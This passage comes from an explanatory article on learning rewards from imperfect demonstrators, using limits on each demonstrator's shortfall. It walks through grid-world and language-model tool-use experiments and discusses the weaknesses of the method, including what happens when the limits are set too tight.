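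They tested the rule on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked to the goal as if the others didn't exist. Adding demonstrators therefore showed more shortcuts without making any individual better. The table gives the average error over 20 random maps, measured as the true optimal policy's shortfall under the chosen reward.

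| Demonstrators | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| One portal each, with limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| More portals each time, with limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| More portals each time, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

In the last two rows, the second demonstrator knew two portals, the third knew three, and so on, which made the twentieth optimal. Maximum entropy improved somewhat with these better demonstrators, but hardly improved with demonstrators who each knew one portal.

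The limits may explain only part of the method's success. Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1, but the rewards add up to 1, so if they are spread evenly over ten or more combinations of state and action, none is larger than 0.1 and no demonstrator can fall short by more than that. The rule for choosing a reward probably explains much of the success, and the maximum-entropy method didn't have the poor baseline to compare with. That method also used a fixed precision of 1 for every demonstrator, and a different value might have improved its results.

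The error measure has a weakness too. A constant reward would have an error of zero, because it makes every policy optimal, including the one that is truly best. A low error therefore means that the reward doesn't penalise the best behaviour, but a machine might still be unable to learn that behaviour from it.

### Teaching a language model to score tool use

Kim and colleagues also applied their method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Five artificial demonstrators could each call only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline wrote "unknown" every time.

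Written answers, unlike a grid, have too many states for a linear program, so Kim and colleagues trained the model to score each step and penalised scores that broke the limits. They then tested whether it scored a correct answer higher than the same answer with one wrong tool. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, it did so 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing. With the limits, the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

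Again, only one of the methods received the baseline, which gave the model direct evidence that "unknown" is a bad answer. Kim and colleagues don't report testing the baseline without the limits, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The win rate also measures only how well the model ranks pairs of answers. As with the spinning robot arm, a reward can rank test pairs well and still lead to bad behaviour when a machine optimises it.

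For large problems, the method estimates what happens after each action from the recordings, so it enforces the conditions only for actions that someone took. In table tennis, it couldn't tell whether an untried stroke could beat all the recorded ones. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this difficulty is partly unavoidable, because nobody can learn the whole feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if the rewards and the environment are linear in known features. They suggest checking individual candidate rewards instead. The data needed for this depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, but their method for large problems has to explore the environment and can't work from recordings alone.

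### If a limit is wrong

All these guarantees assume the limits are true. Suppose the real rewards in the one-decision example are x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, so the weaker player is 0.4 worse. A limit of 0.5 keeps the true reward and still removes a quarter of the triangle. A limit of 0.2 excludes the true reward, and every remaining reward understates how much worse action 2 is. If a machine loses 0.3 whenever it attempts action 1, it should still prefer action 1 under the true reward, because 0.9 − 0.3 is more than 0.5, but it would choose action 2 under any of the remaining rewards.

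The calculation would not reveal the error. A constant reward satisfies any upper limits, so the feasible set is never empty. Tightening the limits only shrinks the set towards rewards under which all the demonstrators are equally good. Lower limits can expose an error because they can make the set empty. For example, if we believe that A is at least 0.3 better than B, and also that B is at most 0.2 below the best, no reward fits both beliefs, so at least one must be wrong.

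It is therefore safer to make limits too loose than too tight. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking how well the result performs on separate data. This works only if we can already recognise good performance. In their tests, they used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, and they don't report whether the demonstrators' true shortfalls were below that.

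The rule of choosing the largest gap makes the exact limit more important. In the one-decision example with the expert and the weaker player, it always selects a reward at the edge of the strip. The inferred loss from the mistake therefore equals the limit we set, whether that is 0.2 or 0.5, and is not a finding about the reward.

As an alternative to excluding rewards, Lazzati and colleagues score each one by how far it places the demonstrator's shortfall outside the stated range. With a limit of 0.2, the true reward in the example would miss the range by 0.2, and a reward of x = 1 and y = 0 would miss it by 0.8. The true reward would still rank below many wrong ones, but it could be chosen if other evidence supported it.

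An outside score can sometimes give a loose but safe limit. If the true reward is the chance of winning a rally, nobody can do better than 100%. The table tennis expert won 55%, so he was at most about 0.45 below the best possible player, apart from the uncertainty in his win rate. Even this limit can exclude some rewards. Suppose he smashed in 10% of rallies and could have done so in 90%. A reward of 1 for every rally with a smash would put him 0.8 below the best, so it can't be the true reward. In tasks like driving, where the rules don't define a score, the limit would have to be a guess.
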